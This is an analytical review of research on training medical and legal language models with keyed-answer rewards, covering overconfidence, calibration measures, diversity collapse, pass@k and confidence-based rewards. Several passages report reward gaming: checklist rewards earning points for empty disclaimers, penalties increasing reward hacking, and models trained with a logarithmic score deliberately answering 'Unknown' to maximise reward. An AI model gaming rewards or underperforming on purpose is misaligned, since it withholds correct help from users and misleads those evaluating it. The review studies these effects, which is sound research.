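Risk-averse students decline to answer even when they have partial knowledge, according to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*. *The progress test of medicine* reports that examiners of the Dutch progress test asked students for their best guess on questions they had skipped, and concluded that formula scoring, which penalizes wrong answers, lowers the percentage of correct answers. The examiners kept the "don't know" option anyway, because they wanted future doctors to learn that they cannot know everything. *The don't know option in progress testing* calls this a choice between bias and random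 error, since a penalty biases scores through differences in students' boldness, while removing it lets luck affect them.

The bias may affect women more than men. In the experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, despite knowing as much. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the gender gap in scores among strong students narrowed when Chile removed penalties from its university entrance exam. But Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found no harm to women from penalties in an experiment with more than 500 students in Spain.

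Certainty-based marking asks students how sure they are of each answer. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, describes the scheme that University College London introduced in 1994. Students choose a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many marks if they are right. If they are wrong, they lose 0, 2 or 6. The expected mark depends on their chance of being right:

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
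|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.20 | −1.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.80 | **2.55** |

Level 2 becomes the best choice when a student has a 67% chance of being right, and level 3 at 80%, so students can expect the best marks by reporting their confidence honestly. This depends on the exact penalties. Gardner-Medwin describes a similar-looking scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3, under which a student should always choose level 3 or leave the question blank.

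In six exams with about 350 students each, certainty-based scores were more reliable than the percentage of correct answers (0.925 against 0.873 on a standard measure). Gardner-Medwin found no significant gender differences among students who had practised with the scheme. However, the scheme may not help students learn more medicine. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found no improvement in final exam scores.

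Certainty-based marking keeps the single key and changes only how many marks an answer earns, so one can defend keyed answers without defending a reward that is always 1 or 0.

The comparison with students fails in several ways. An exam mostly measures what a student has learned elsewhere, whereas a reward changes the model directly. AlphaMed's training used 512 attempts in each of 300 steps, 153,600 in total, with little other training to offset them. Students can also read the marking scheme in advance and adjust their answers to it, but GRPO can reinforce doubt only if some of the model's attempts already contain it.

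The fairness argument against penalties doesn't apply to models, because it depends on students' reluctance to guess, and GRPO just compares rewards. A better reason to avoid penalties is that subtracting points for wrong answers in Med-RLVR slightly lowered the model's accuracy and increased reward hacking.

### Empty hedges

A model doesn't show that it knows its limits by ending every reply with "consult a doctor." If the phrase follows answers that are 95% likely to be right as well as those that are 55% likely, the patient can't use it to tell them apart. In the rent case, a model can safely tell any tenant that "the law varies, so ask a lawyer." It needs more knowledge to give a conditional answer, which has to include where the tenant may withhold rent and on what conditions.

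A carelessly designed reward could encourage empty disclaimers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recomputed the checklist reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The paper tested generic medical content, but a stock disclaimer could earn points in the same way if a checklist asked for caution.

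A single-answer reward gives no credit for "ask a lawyer", but it also gives none for a good conditional answer. Sometimes the cautious reply is correct, as when a person with chest pain at home needs to go to hospital. The objection to rewarding doubt is therefore best read as a requirement that any such reward be higher when the doubt is justified than when it isn't.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to claims that experiments or surveys of experts could test:

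| Claim | Critics of the single-answer reward expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on medical and legal keys makes models overconfident | This happens regularly | It varies, and later training can correct it |
| Models lose the diagnoses they stop giving | Training removes many of them | Models can still list them when asked |
| Separate confidence training works outside mathematics and programming | Disputed keys will spoil it | Calibration will improve at little cost in accuracy |
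| Rewards for lists, abstention and conditional answers can resist padding and empty hedges | Careful design will be enough | Models will find the cheapest way to score |
| Once the facts are known, experts usually agree on one answer | Too often they do not, especially in law | They agree often enough for a key to be useful |

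## Does training on keyed answers make models overconfident?

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR are systematically overconfident and that rewarding correct answers does not make them calibrated. It adds that some systems use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to review, so a wrong answer given with high confidence goes unreviewed.

A model that is overconfident after training may have been overconfident before it. To tell whether training caused the overconfidence, researchers have to measure the same model before and after. Several teams have done this, mostly with mathematics and general knowledge. They found that training on keyed answers lowers calibration error on questions like the training questions and tends to raise it on unrelated subjects.

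### The same model before and after

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a plain single-answer reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These are general-knowledge questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

Training raised the model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

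Damani and colleagues summarise this by saying that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their numbers support a narrower claim. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. The trained model's ECE matched this on both HotpotQA (0.37) and the other questions (0.46). Its Brier scores were the same as its ECEs, as they would be for a model that is always 100% confident. Before training, its average stated confidence was at most about 93%, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. Training therefore seems to have raised an already very confident model to about 100% confidence. ECE still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by much more than confidence did. On the other questions, accuracy did not rise to offset the increase in confidence.

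Even before training, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones. The researchers also report AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.54 before training and 0.50 after, both on HotpotQA and on the other subjects.

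The prompt affected calibration about as much as the training did. Telling the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE on the other subjects from 0.46 to 0.39. The untrained model might have improved with the same instruction, so this doesn't rule out harm from the training, but it does suggest that the harm was modest.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. After training on 15,000 problems, the same model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and its ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but its ECE on other subjects rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on problems from the same collection, and Ma and colleagues trained one on a different collection. The first two rows of the table below are from Damani and colleagues, the next three from Lee and Lee, and the last from Ma and colleagues. All ECE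 figures are for stated confidence.

| Model and training questions | ECE on the training subject | ECE on other subjects | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53.3% → 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 47.8% → 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 43.5% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 51.4% → 47.2% |
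| Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 46.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.435 → 0.372 | – | – |

On other subjects, ECE rose by 0.01 to 0.14, and the increases don't all have the same cause. The Llama model's ECE rose by 0.09 while its accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, so more than half of the increase could come from the model making more mistakes with the same confidence. For Qwen3-8B, lost accuracy explains only about 0.04 of the 0.14 increase, and most of the rest probably comes from higher confidence. The Llama model is also a poor test of how the reward affects a model with no earlier exposure to such rewards, because it had already been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with rewards for correct answers.

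One result from Lee and Lee's experiment goes against the critics. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.66. On other subjects, the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO worsens calibration, even though ECE fell in their own experiment. Their best evidence is that the model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They also report a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a second measure, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their own formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, but they report an ECE of 0.248 alongside the 0.362. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, so the reported increase is weak evidence.

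### Stated numbers, token probabilities and wording

"Confidence" can mean several things. Suppose a model reasons about the chest-pain patient and answers "reflux". It may write "confidence: 0.9" beside the answer. It also assigned the token "reflux" a probability, which a developer with access to the model can look up. And it may write "this is almost certainly reflux" or "reflux seems most likely", which is usually all that a patient sees. These three measures can indicate different levels of confidence, and training affects them differently.

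A single-answer reward changes a model's token probabilities but creates no incentive to change the confidence it states. A model trained until it always answered "reflux" would give that token a probability of 1 and be right for 55% of these patients. Its token probabilities would then have an ECE of 0.45, regardless of the confidence it stated.

Rewarding the keyed answer pushes a model towards one final answer, but not towards one way of reaching it. Many differently worded responses can end in the keyed answer, and a model that spreads its probability over all of them earns the same full reward. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim to prove that, without a penalty for concentrating probability, any policy that maximises accuracy puts all its probability on a single response, reasoning included.

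After training on HotpotQA, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.50, but Damani and colleagues got 0.72 from the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The token probabilities therefore still contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the stated confidence reflected none of it. The probabilities were far too high overall, with an ECE of 0.36, but a developer could rescale them and use their ordering. They were less informative elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.60 on the other subjects, and only 0.52 on mathematics for the model trained on mathematics.

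None of these before-and-after comparisons scored the model's wording, so they can't show whether training spreads firm phrases such as "this is typical of reflux" to answers where they aren't justified. For a patient who sees no confidence score, that may be the most important effect.

### Why the final token is almost always certain

A comparison between two ways of training on the same key helps to show where the problem lies. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One task was answering commonsense questions and the other was judging whether a prompt is safe. For each task, they took 500 questions with keyed answers and either trained the model to reproduce the keyed answer directly (supervised fine-tuning) or trained it with GRPO and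 a single-answer reward. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. These are the ECE figures for the largest model:

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| XSTest | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

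Yaldiz and colleagues write in their abstract that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models", but in their results GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test. The models were overconfident both before and after training, and the researchers attribute most of the drop in ECE to better accuracy. ECE also fell on the two tests held out of training, perhaps because those tests resemble the training questions much more closely than trivia resembles mathematics.

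Supervised fine-tuning used the same keys and gave much better calibration, which makes it hard to blame the single keyed answer alone. The likely reason is the way it scores the model. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the keyed answer, and this penalty is a proper scoring rule. Take the chest-pain patients again, and compare a model whose probabilities match the true ones with a model that gives reflux 0.97 and each other condition 0.01:

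| Model's probabilities | Average penalty in supervised fine-tuning (lower is better) | Average single-answer reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.405 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.538 |

Supervised fine-tuning favours the honest probabilities, and the single-answer reward favours the exaggerated ones, although both use the same keys.

The experiment does not completely isolate this difference, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, while the fine-tuned models answered at once. The fine-tuned models were also less accurate, by about 3 percentage points on average, so a developer who switched to supervised fine-tuning would get fewer correct answers.

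The decision token evidently just repeats a choice already made in the model's reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in about 95% to 99.9% of them. They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer, and had the model generate the decision again. The decision changed to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1.

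The paper concludes that GRPO can't fix the overconfidence because it has almost no hesitant responses to reinforce. This explanation is correct but incomplete. More hesitant responses wouldn't be enough, because the reward function gives no extra credit for hesitation.

The finding also limits what we can learn from the decision token's probability. An untrained model might reach different conclusions in eight attempts at the chest-pain case and still write each one with a probability above 0.99. Someone who reads only that probability will think the model is certain. Training that makes all eight attempts agree would remove the only visible sign of doubt while hardly changing the decision token's probability.

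### What the medical evidence adds

None of the before-and-after comparisons involved training on medical or legal exams. The nearest result for medicine comes from Puri and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of short patient descriptions with lists of plausible diagnoses. After training with a single-answer reward, the model's diagnoses were right about half the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.34. This is poor calibration, though the same method produced worse results on a hard version of HotpotQA (0.48) and on programming (0.56). A version trained with a reward for accurate confidence reached 0.02 on DDXPlus, so good calibration was possible on these cases. But the researchers compared calibration between trained models, so we can't tell from the 0.34 whether training raised or lowered the model's calibration error.

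*CARE* (2026) likewise objects that existing reinforcement learning for models that answer questions about medical images rewards correct answers without addressing whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. This is an argument about the incentive, and it doesn't show how training changes the models' confidence.

If the pattern from mathematics and trivia carries over, a model trained on licensing questions would look better calibrated on other licensing questions and worse on tasks that don't resemble them. A doctor's conversation with a real patient may well be such a task. For law, this prediction rests only on analogy. All the models in these calibration studies also have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

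Better prompts are unlikely to fully fix overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on medical image questions and found no prompting method that consistently improved calibration. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all, and many ways of asking models to state their confidence made calibration worse. Asking for several candidate answers instead of one was a partial exception. Confidence based on repeated sampling was better calibrated overall than stated confidence, but it takes more computing.

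### What finished models can and cannot show

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* compares released models with doctors. It is the preprint of a study that McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The study uses script concordance testing, an old method from medical education. Each question describes a patient, adds a new piece of information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the score depends on how well an answer agrees with theirs.

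Suppose the chest-pain patient's first blood test for heart damage is normal. Of ten panel members, six say that acute coronary syndrome is now less likely, three say that nothing has changed, and one says that it is much less likely. The usual scoring gives 1 for the most popular answer and partial credit for the others in proportion to their votes. A model that answers "no change" earns 0.5, and one that answers "much less likely" earns about 0.17 because it has the direction right but overstates the change, whereas a single-answer reward would give both 0.

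The researchers gave 750 such questions, from ten datasets, to four models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat students on several exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The researchers were surprised that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored only 58.5%, because it usually beat GPT-4o on other medical tests.

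That result is weak support for critics of the single-answer reward, although reinforcement learning was central to o1-preview's training. The two models differ in more than one part of their training, and the test measures agreement with a panel, not calibration. A model could score badly because it misunderstands the new information and still assign suitably low confidence to its answers. These models are also from 2024, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones.

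ICT&health's news report on the study, *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, adds that some tuning meant to make models "more helpful" has increased their overconfidence. Such tuning often relies on people's preferences between answers instead of an answer key. If this tuning did, some of a finished model's overconfidence may come from a stage of training that doesn't use keyed answers, and comparing the model with another finished model won't show how much.

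A broader comparison of 21 language models has the same limits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models were better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive information but still fell short at producing differential diagnoses when information was lacking. Good calibration would be most useful when information is lacking, as it is when the chest-pain patient arrives. But accuracy figures don't show whether a model that does badly at that stage also states high confidence in its answer.

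## Are the other diagnoses lost or only left unsaid?

A model that always answers "reflux" in the chest-pain case may still be able to name the other three conditions when someone asks for a list. If so, a doctor can recover them with a better prompt, but if training has removed them, only more training will help. The few medical experiments suggest that models retain much of the knowledge they stop expressing, but also that training on exam questions can leave a model very bad at writing lists.

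### Three diagnoses on request

Puri and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They asked Qwen3-8B for three diagnoses of each DDXPlus patient, before and after training it to give only one. They also asked the trained model for one diagnosis three separate times.

| Model and request | Coverage | Share of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a list of three | 0.31 | 0.93 |
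| Trained on single answers, asked for a list of three | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Trained on single answers, asked three times for one | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The paper defines coverage as the number of correct answers divided by the number given, so a list scores 1 if all three of its diagnoses are on the patient's reference list. (Some of the paper's programming results exceed 1, which this formula rules out, so the researchers may have counted correct answers per list instead. The ranking of the models is the same either way.)

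Training more than doubled the coverage of the model's lists, although it never rewarded a second diagnosis. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single-answer reward makes a model lose the alternatives. The model presumably learned which conditions go with which findings, and could use that knowledge to write a list as well as to give one answer.

Some of the gain may come from learning the expected names for diseases rather than from better diagnosis. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, and one reference list in the paper contains "Pulmonary neoplasm" and "Possible NSTEMI / STEMI". An untrained model that wrote "lung cancer" and "heart attack" would get no credit for either. Training on DDXPlus teaches a model the expected names, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects. The gain was also smaller for a version that Puri and colleagues trained to give one answer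 with an accurate confidence. It scored 0.49 when asked for three diagnoses, and the untrained model scored 0.41 with the matching prompt.

### Four diagnoses in thirty answers

The same paper contains evidence for the critics. Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model about each patient 30 times and got about four distinct diagnoses on average. A model they had trained to give sets of three answers produced about eight distinct diagnoses across ten sets, which is also 30 answers in total.

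A model that repeats itself like this can still write good lists. Suppose a model answers "reflux" in the chest-pain case 97% of the time and each of the other conditions 1% of the time. Thirty separate answers will contain 1.8 distinct diagnoses on average, compared with 3.7 from a model that names each condition as often as it occurs. But once the first model has put "reflux" at the top of a list, the instructions forbid repeating it, so a condition with a 1% chance of being the only answer may have a high chance of being the second item.

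The researchers also didn't report how many distinct diagnoses the untrained model gives in 30 attempts, so we can't tell from the figure of four how far training reduced the number. They didn't report ten lists of three from the single-answer model either. That would have been a fairer comparison, because the model trained on sets earned nothing for a set that contained repeats. Even the advantage in coverage is uncertain. The model trained on sets scores 0.79 in the main results, but 0.68 in an appendix for what appears to be the same setting, which is hardly better than the single-answer model's 0.67.

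### AlphaMed's missing lists

Taveekitworachai and colleagues got much worse lists from one model trained on exam questions. They turned four medical exam sets into open-ended questions, asked models to list all possible answers in order of likelihood, and had GPT-4.1 mini check whether the keyed answer appeared anywhere in the list. Their measure, "list accuracy", is the share of questions where it did, so it doesn't show whether the other items were sensible.

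They compared three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of it they trained with GRPO on AlphaMed's multiple-choice questions, and a 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed built on the same starting model. The last column below is estimated by dividing the average list length including empty lists by the average excluding them.

| Model | List accuracy | Items per valid list | Replies with a valid list |
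|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.96% | 2.39 | about 100% |
| Their exam-trained model | 40.06% | 2.29 | about 100% |
| The same, without a format reward | 37.91% | 1.97 | about 99% |
| The same, with twice the training | 35.46% | 1.74 | about 100% |
| AlphaMed | 19.25% | 2.59 | about 75% |
| AlphaMed after a second round of multiple-choice training | 3.57% | 1.45 | about 41% |

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that their own exam training didn't change list accuracy, while AlphaMed's list accuracy was less than half that of the starting model. They suggest this may be because AlphaMed had about twice as many training steps, or because its reward had no component for format. They tested each change on their own model, but not both together, and neither came close to reproducing AlphaMed's result. Longer training did shorten the lists, from 2.29 items to 1.74, as one would expect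 if the model were starting to default to one answer.

About a quarter of AlphaMed's replies contained no valid list. This explains only part of the problem, because its accuracy on valid lists was only about 26%. When asked for a single short answer without options, it scored 9.5%, compared with the starting model's 43.2%. Telling it to reason first raised its score to 24.5%, so some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there.

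The second round of multiple-choice training made the lists much worse, but it raised AlphaMed's accuracy on open-ended questions with one answer from 9.5% to 18.6%. A loss of medical knowledge would not easily explain both changes. With a round of list training instead, AlphaMed's list accuracy rose to 57.3%, slightly above the 56.6% that the starting model reached with the same training, so AlphaMed's earlier training had evidently done no lasting harm. But list training uses medical questions and their keyed answers, so it could have retaught the model some diagnoses.

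A less prominent result in the same paper points more clearly to habit. The researchers trained the starting model on open-ended questions with one keyed answer each. When they told it to reason first and included a format reward, its list accuracy fell to 3.6%, and about nine in ten replies contained no valid list. Without either, its list accuracy rose ten points to 49.9%. Both runs used the same questions and keyed answers, so the single key can't by itself explain the drop.

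Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase medical knowledge that isn't used in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's MedQA accuracy went from 53.5% to 52.5% in English and from 82.8% to 82.9% in Chinese after training on a single diagnostic task.

### Pass@k and what it leaves out

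Researchers in mathematics have argued about a similar question since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here are the results for the two models from the 30-answer example, averaged over many chest-pain patients whose true conditions follow the usual probabilities:

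| Attempts (k) | Names each condition as often as it occurs | Answers "reflux" 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The model that nearly always outputs "reflux" does better with one attempt and much worse with eight. With 256 attempts it does almost as well, because even an answer it gives 1% of the time usually appears at least once.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this kind of crossover on real mathematics problems. Models trained with RLVR outperformed their untrained versions for small k, but the untrained versions overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. This suggested that training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but less able to solve some that they had solved only occasionally. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise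 concluded that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve without expanding it. On two mathematics tests, the range grew partway through training but ended up smaller than at the start.

The main objection to pass@k is that it also counts correct answers reached by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct, and reports that by this measure RLVR improves results at every k. The objection is stronger for multiple-choice medical exams, where random guessing usually finds the correct option within eight attempts.

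Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found gains and losses in the same training run. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model solved about 26% of problems on one attempt and 80% within 256 attempts, averaged over two hard mathematics tests. After five passes through the training questions, the figures were 37.3% and 75.2%, and after twenty they were 37.7% and 70.6%. The last fifteen passes therefore raised the one-attempt figure by only 0.4 points and lowered the 256-attempt figure by 4.6. Training enabled the model to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but a larger number that it had previously solved within 256 attempts became ones it could not.

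They blame continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has a success rate of roughly one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts practically certain. More training on it can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers. The researchers also trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, giving wrong answers a reward of −1 so that the model could learn even when all eight failed. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on the harder tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that choosing better training problems can extend what a model can solve. The dispute now seems to be more about how long to train and on which questions than about whether RLVR must narrow a model.

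The closest medical evidence concerns images. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) reports that when the test images resembled the training images, reinforcement learning often improved a model's accuracy on a single attempt but could lower its pass@16, the share of questions it answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts. These drops were more common when training started from a general model than from one already trained on medical examples.

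Pass@k also fails to show when a model stops giving one of several acceptable answers. If two drugs would suit a patient equally well, a model that stops recommending one of them still has a perfect pass@k. To measure this kind of loss, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues built problems with many correct solutions and a program that can tell them apart (*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, 2026). They calculated the chance that two correct responses give different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this chance was lower after training than before in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of programming problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

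The model's answers narrowed in these experiments even though the reward accepted every correct solution. D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. If one solution happens to appear slightly more often in the model's attempts, training reinforces it more often, and it becomes more common still. A model trained with a medical answer key that accepts both a blood count and a urinalysis could therefore still end up recommending only one.

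Large commercial models can be just as repetitive. On problems that ask for a valid colouring of a network, all 1,024 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts missed many known solutions. We don't know how varied the model's answers were before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result what caused the repetition. Still, the result shows that asking repeatedly is a poor way to find out what else a model could say.

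### How to tell a loss from a habit

An experiment on this question would train one model on keyed medical answers, save copies along the way, and test every copy on the same patients in several ways. For aortic dissection in the chest-pain case, the two explanations predict:

| Test after training | If the model has a habit of giving one answer | If training removed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
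| Ask many times for one diagnosis | Dissection is rare | Dissection is rare |
| Ask for four diagnoses | Dissection appears, unless the model can no longer write lists | Dissection is missing |
| Ask whether dissection is plausible, and which findings would support it | As good an answer as before | A worse answer |
| Train briefly on lists about other subjects, then ask for four diagnoses | Dissection appears | Dissection is still missing |

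Repeatedly asking for one diagnosis gives the same result whether the other diagnoses are lost or only left unsaid, so pass@k can't distinguish the two. Brief training to bring out the unsaid diagnoses has to avoid medicine, because it may otherwise teach a lost diagnosis again, as AlphaMed's list training could have done.

Clinicians would need to write the reference lists, and the scoring would have to accept synonyms. Every model should give the same number of diagnoses, since a longer list is more likely to contain the right one. The researchers should count missing lists separately from wrong ones. A control model should get the same amount of training on the same questions without the single-answer reward, because any further training can damage skills it doesn't cover. The results also need to show rare, dangerous conditions separately, because average coverage could rise, as it did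 on DDXPlus, even if aortic dissection disappeared from the lists.

None of these studies tested legal answers. In the rent case, the equivalent of asking for a list of diagnoses would be asking whether the tenant may withhold rent in each of several named jurisdictions.

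## Can a reward for stated confidence repair calibration?

A doctor who reads "reflux" needs to know how far to trust that answer, whether or not the model can still list other diagnoses on request. One compromise between critics and defenders of answer keys is to keep the key, have the model state its confidence in its answer, and score both. In experiments, this greatly reduces calibration error on questions like those used in training, but more error remains on other subjects. The stated confidence is a forecast of whether the answer matches the key, which isn't always what a patient or client wants to know.

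### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

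Suppose an answer has a chance p of matching the key and the model states a confidence of q. The average reward is then

expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right, whichever answer it gives. That leaves p², which is largest for the likeliest answer. The best reply is therefore the likeliest answer with an honest confidence, which is the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove. In the chest-pain case, the expected rewards are:

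| Reply | Single-answer reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Reflux, 0.55" | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| "Reflux, 0.95" | 0.55 | 0.1425 |
| "Reflux, 1.0" | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "Acute coronary syndrome, 0.30" | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "I cannot tell yet, 0" | 0 | 0 |

Overstating the confidence now costs something. But an honest guess still earns more than an abstention, however small its chance of being right.

### Why a logarithmic score can fail

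The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a fixed answer, the average is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p, so honest confidence again earns the highest average score. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. The heavier penalty could be attractive in medicine, where a confident error may do the most harm.

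Adding this score to the reward for correctness can favor deliberately wrong answers. "Reflux, 0.55" has an expected reward of 0.55 + 0.55 ln(0.55) + 0.45 ln(0.45), or about −0.14. A surely wrong answer such as "broken toe", with a confidence of 0, gets 0 + ln(1) = 0. The wrong answer gets the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

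Damani and colleagues give the general condition for avoiding this. A right answer can incur a larger penalty than a wrong one stated with the same confidence q, and the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the difference at every q. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

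They tested this on an artificial task in which a model sees up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and unknown odds, then predicts the next draw. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not learn this behavior, and it reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07.

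Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find deliberate wrong answers on realistic questions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and split its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
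| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses are proportionally largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user could mistake this for caution, although the same model trained with a different reward answers many of these questions correctly. Damani and colleagues may have missed the effect because they tested with both relevant paragraphs present. Tan and colleagues also saw almost no loss on the unaltered HotpotQA (64.7% against 65.7%). Reducing the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size removed the problem.

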